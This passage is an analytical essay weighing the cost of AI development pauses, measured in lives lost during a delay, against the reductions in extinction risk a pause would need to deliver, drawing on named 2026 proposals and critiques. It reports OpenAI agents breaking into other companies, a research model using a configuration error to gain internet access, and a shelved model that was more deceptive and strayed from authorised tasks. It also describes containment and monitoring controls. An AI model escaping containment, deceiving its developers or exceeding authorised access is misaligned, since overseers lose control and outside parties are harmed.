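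The AI Futures Project also wants a pause as soon as possible. Lifland (2026) says in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the group would use the pause to show China that the United States was serious, then try to negotiate an international slowdown lasting many years. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume, going as slowly as they could without losing.

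Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want the most far-reaching halt. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and that governments should therefore ban its development worldwide. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, who work at the same research institute as Yudkowsky and Soares, would implement such a ban.

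### Counting the deaths

The 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom cites give a rough way to price a delay. Suppose superintelligence would end nearly all these deaths at once if it went well, and each day of delay would postpone that by a day. A delay of 60 to 90 days would then cost 10 to 15 million lives. Extinction would kill everyone alive, or about 8.25 billion people. A 60-day delay therefore saves lives on balance if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than

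10.2 million / 8.25 billion = 0.12 percentage points

For 90 days the figure is 0.19 points, and for a year, in which 62 million people die, it is 0.75 points.

A 60-day waiting period could delay superintelligence by more or less than 60 days. Companies would have to wait again with each much stronger model, which would lengthen the total delay. But they could also continue their research with the previous model, which is only slightly worse, and this would shorten it. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added both effects to a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37.

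Lifland's own results are similar. Waiting 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic is also putting off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland estimates that this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime, though he thinks the true delay is slightly longer.

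| | Delay | Deaths during the delay | Fall in extinction risk needed (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week hold on pretraining | 2 to 3 days | 0.3 to 0.5 million | 0.004 to 0.006 |
| 14-day wait, as modelled | 37 days | 6 million | 0.08 |
| 60-day wait, counted day for day | 60 days | 10 million | 0.12 |
| 90-day wait, counted day for day | 90 days | 15 million | 0.19 |
| 60-day wait, as modelled | 126 days | 21 million | 0.26 |
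| One year | 1 year | 62 million | 0.75 |
| Ten years | 10 years | 620 million | 7.5 |

To be worth its cost, the modelled 60-day wait has to remove about a twentieth of the risk if that risk is 5%, the median answer in the researchers' survey, or about a fortieth if it is 10%, the low end of Amodei's range. For the sceptics who put the risk at 0.12%, the wait could not be worth its cost even if it removed the risk completely.

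Gould and Bostock point out that Amodei argued for an extra year or two, while his main proposal would add about four months. The table shows that a four-month delay could still be worthwhile, but only if it brings some of the safety progress he expects from a longer one.

Long delays are much harder to justify by counting the lives of people alive today. A delay that removed a 5% risk entirely would break even at about six and a half years, and one that removed a 10% risk would break even at about 13 years. Yudkowsky and Soares can defend a longer ban because they think an attempt to build superintelligence would almost certainly fail. A death during a delay counts against the delay only if superintelligence would have saved that person. If the chance of failure were 95%, each day of delay would lose 8,500 lives on average, not 170,000.

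A permanent ban puts no such limit on the benefits lost. Its supporters have to believe that nobody will ever learn to build superintelligence safely, that people can get most of the benefits from weaker systems, or that a world without superintelligence is better for some other reason.

The worked example leads to a similar answer for the modelled 60-day wait. Suppose each year of delay lowers the value of success by 1 point. A delay of 126 days then lowers it by about a third of a point. With a catastrophe valued at 0, the wait is worthwhile if it reduces the average risk from 4.8% at full speed to about 4.5%.

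### Which assumptions favour speed?

The next table starts from the 60-day delay, which needs a fall of 0.12 percentage points, and changes one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | Fall in risk needed (percentage points) | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| AI would prevent only half of all deaths | 0.06 | Delay |
| AI would give each person 10 more years, not an indefinitely long life | 0.025 | Delay |
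| Two future generations of the same size also count | 0.04 | Delay |
| The catastrophe would kill half of humanity, not all | 0.25 | Speed |
| Superintelligence would also remove a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from other causes | 0.14 | Speed |

In the second row, people who die during the delay lose 10 years each, while the average person would lose 50 years to extinction, the 40 they have left plus the 10 extra. The threshold therefore falls to a fifth of its original level.

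The assumption that superintelligence would end deaths "at once" matters surprisingly little. If cures arrived gradually over 20 years, a 60-day delay would make each one arrive 60 days later, so the total number of extra deaths would be the same. The delay would cause fewer deaths only if some cures would still arrive on time, for instance because existing models could find them or because clinical trials were the bottleneck.

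Whether a wait is worthwhile also depends on which uses it blocks. Amodei's rule would stop a company from using a new model to build better models, but would let hospitals and drug researchers use it immediately. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes letting a company use a new model internally only for safety testing until the wait ends. This stricter rule would catch more dangers but also delay more of the company's useful work.

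Short delays also look less harmful under actual death rates than in Bostrom's timing model, which assumes that 2.5% of people die each year. The real figure is about 0.75%, because most people alive today are young enough to survive a delay of a few years.

### Who should set the pace?

Some critics object more to who is asking for the delay than to its length. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", a term for a company shaping the rules meant to control it and using them against its competitors.

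The charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. Amodei wants compulsory risk assessments and outside testing, which a rich company can afford more easily than a small one. But a waiting period hurts the leading company most, because its rivals can use the time to catch up. Investors do not seem to have expected Anthropic's 14-day wait to hurt it much. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, notes that the company's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the news. A single morning's trading is weak evidence, however.

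Karpf (2026) makes a related complaint in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, though he wants stronger regulation. He believes Amodei is sincere, but he sees Anthropic as a company that is winning the race and wasn't worried enough to delay its stock market listing. In his view, the company's proposals all happen to benefit it, and it can revise them whenever they get in its way.

Karpf is especially doubtful about embedded evaluators, outside inspectors who would have nearly the same access as employees. Amodei, who proposes them, compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He argues that an evaluator earning a fifth as much as the engineers at the next desk would eventually apply for a job with them. He thinks the arrangement would look more like Enron's with its auditor,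 Arthur Andersen, which failed to stop Enron's accounting fraud.

Amodei partly answers this in his November essay. He now wants a law that would make every frontier company accept evaluators and let the government block dangerous training and releases. The problem of pay remains, and it also affects the break-even, because if nobody reliably checks that companies are waiting, honest ones may lose time without making anyone safer.

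In October, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Gans debated whether anyone should hold AI back in advance. Acemoglu thinks companies may be building "distorted intelligence" rather than superintelligence. On this view, OpenAI's agents broke into other companies because nobody could fully specify the targets they were trained to follow, and such systems will fail more often as people demand more of them. In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, Gans (2026) describes Acemoglu's remedy as confining AI to safe domains and treating it more like a dangerous germ than an everyday tool.

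Gans objects that walls would prevent experiments through which people discover what AI is good for, and leave the rest to a few insiders. If companies had built walls from the start, he says, most people would never have used AI. He would deal with harms after they appear, as societies do with people who behave badly.

Acemoglu's walls would rule out some uses of AI rather than delay it, so the 170,000 deaths a day count against them only if they block medical uses. Gans's approach, like his earlier model, doesn't protect against extinction, and OpenAI's agents attacked other companies before anyone stopped them.

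Acemoglu also argues that a technology this important should not be left to experts, and that the public needs a democratic say in its direction. The lives calculation partly supports him. It shows how much a delay must reduce risk to be worth its cost, but experts disagree too widely about the risk to claim they have settled the question for everyone else.

### What OpenAI's pauses cost and produced

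OpenAI stopped some of its own work several times in 2026, which gives a little evidence about short pauses. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the July breach had forced the company to pause model training, Axios reported.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company meant to release. Staff used the time to strengthen research environments, attack them to look for weaknesses, and extend monitoring. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer while it ran smaller ones to check that the safeguards worked. Many other jobs also had to wait until staff moved them to upgraded environments, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

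According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, and OpenAI says it won't pass this on to customers. This is close to the 23.7% that Anthropic's first classifiers added. Unlike the pause, the monitoring is a continuing cost. In return, OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern being discovered.

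The August work did not prevent another escape. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that in September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training now has no live internet access, the company continually tests the containment with its strongest models, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

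During the second pause, OpenAI also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI admits that these documents can't yet be as rigorous as those used in aviation or nuclear power.

Around the same time, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers probably waited only about a month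 longer for a new model.

The two dated pauses lasted 25 days in all. If they had delayed superintelligence by that long, they would have had to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.05 percentage points to be worth their cost. The real delay was probably much shorter, because OpenAI stopped only part of its work and its competitors carried on. Anthropic said in August that it did not need to slow down, a few weeks before Amodei called on the whole industry to do so.

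The benefits are harder to measure. Better containment makes a repeat of the July attack less likely, but it doesn't make the models better aligned. The shelved model is the clearest case of a safety measure stopping something, but it was stopped by tests that OpenAI was willing to act on and could have run without a pause.

Even so, the two pauses seem to have been worthwhile, because they led to specific repairs and the company resumed releasing new models within weeks. They provide much less support for a pause of several years, because engineers can fix a faulty test environment in two weeks, but nobody knows how long it would take to make a superintelligence safe.

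### How a pause could fail

A pause would be useless if safety research made no progress during it, and even steady progress may not be enough. Suppose research lowers the risk by a tenth each year. A 60-day wait is expected to give researchers 126 more days, which would lower the risk by about 3.6% of its starting level. The wait would then save more lives than it loses only if the starting risk is above roughly 7%.

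A short wait may also be too brief to reveal the most serious problems. annawang expects more capable models to have faults that take longer to find, such as those that appear only when many agents work together or a task goes on for weeks. She suggests starting with a wait of about 10 days and raising it to as many as 90. Lifland doubts that researchers are within a year or two of knowing how to make superintelligence safe, even with help from AI. If he is right, a brief delay would be worthwhile only if it prevented smaller accidents or gave governments time to agree on a longer one.

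Companies could also disagree about whether a model was safe enough. Lifland would rather limit the computing power companies can use for AI research, because this slows them down without anyone having to judge a particular model. A fixed waiting period would also reduce the need for such judgments, although someone must still decide which models are strong enough to trigger it.

A pause can increase the danger if rivals carry on. Suppose again that a careful developer has a 5% risk of disaster and a careless one has a 20% risk, but that the careful one is ahead and waiting would lower its risk to 4.5%. Waiting would no longer reduce the total risk if it gave the rival more than about a 3% chance of overtaking. Counting the deaths during a 126-day delay lowers that limit to about 1.5%.

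Amodei and Lifland therefore draw different conclusions from the same argument about China. Amodei wants a delay short enough for the United States to keep its lead. Lifland thinks such a delay is far too short, and so puts an agreement with China first. A short delay that bound every American company would be safer than one that Anthropic observed alone, but it would still use up some of the country's lead.

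The end of a pause can also be dangerous. If a government stops large training runs but researchers keep improving their algorithms, the first run afterwards will produce a bigger jump in capability. For this reason, annawang would let companies continue training during the wait. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, a six-week hold on training would let the next run use its computing power about 23% more effectively, and a one-year hold would let it use that power six times as effectively. The one-year jump would use up all of Anthropic's old sixfold safety buffer. A government could reduce the danger by lifting the limit in stages.

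wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that AI progress depends on a wave of investment that would be difficult to restart. A pause would then probably become an AI winter, a long period of scarce funding and slow progress. wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

A long winter seems unlikely after a 60-day wait during which companies can still sell their newest models. It is more plausible under the Sanders-Casar bill, whose pause would last until a regulator that does not yet exist was ready. If such a pause had a 10% chance of causing a ten-year winter, the expected loss would rise by 62 million lives, and the pause would have to lower the chance of extinction by another 0.75 percentage points to make up for it.
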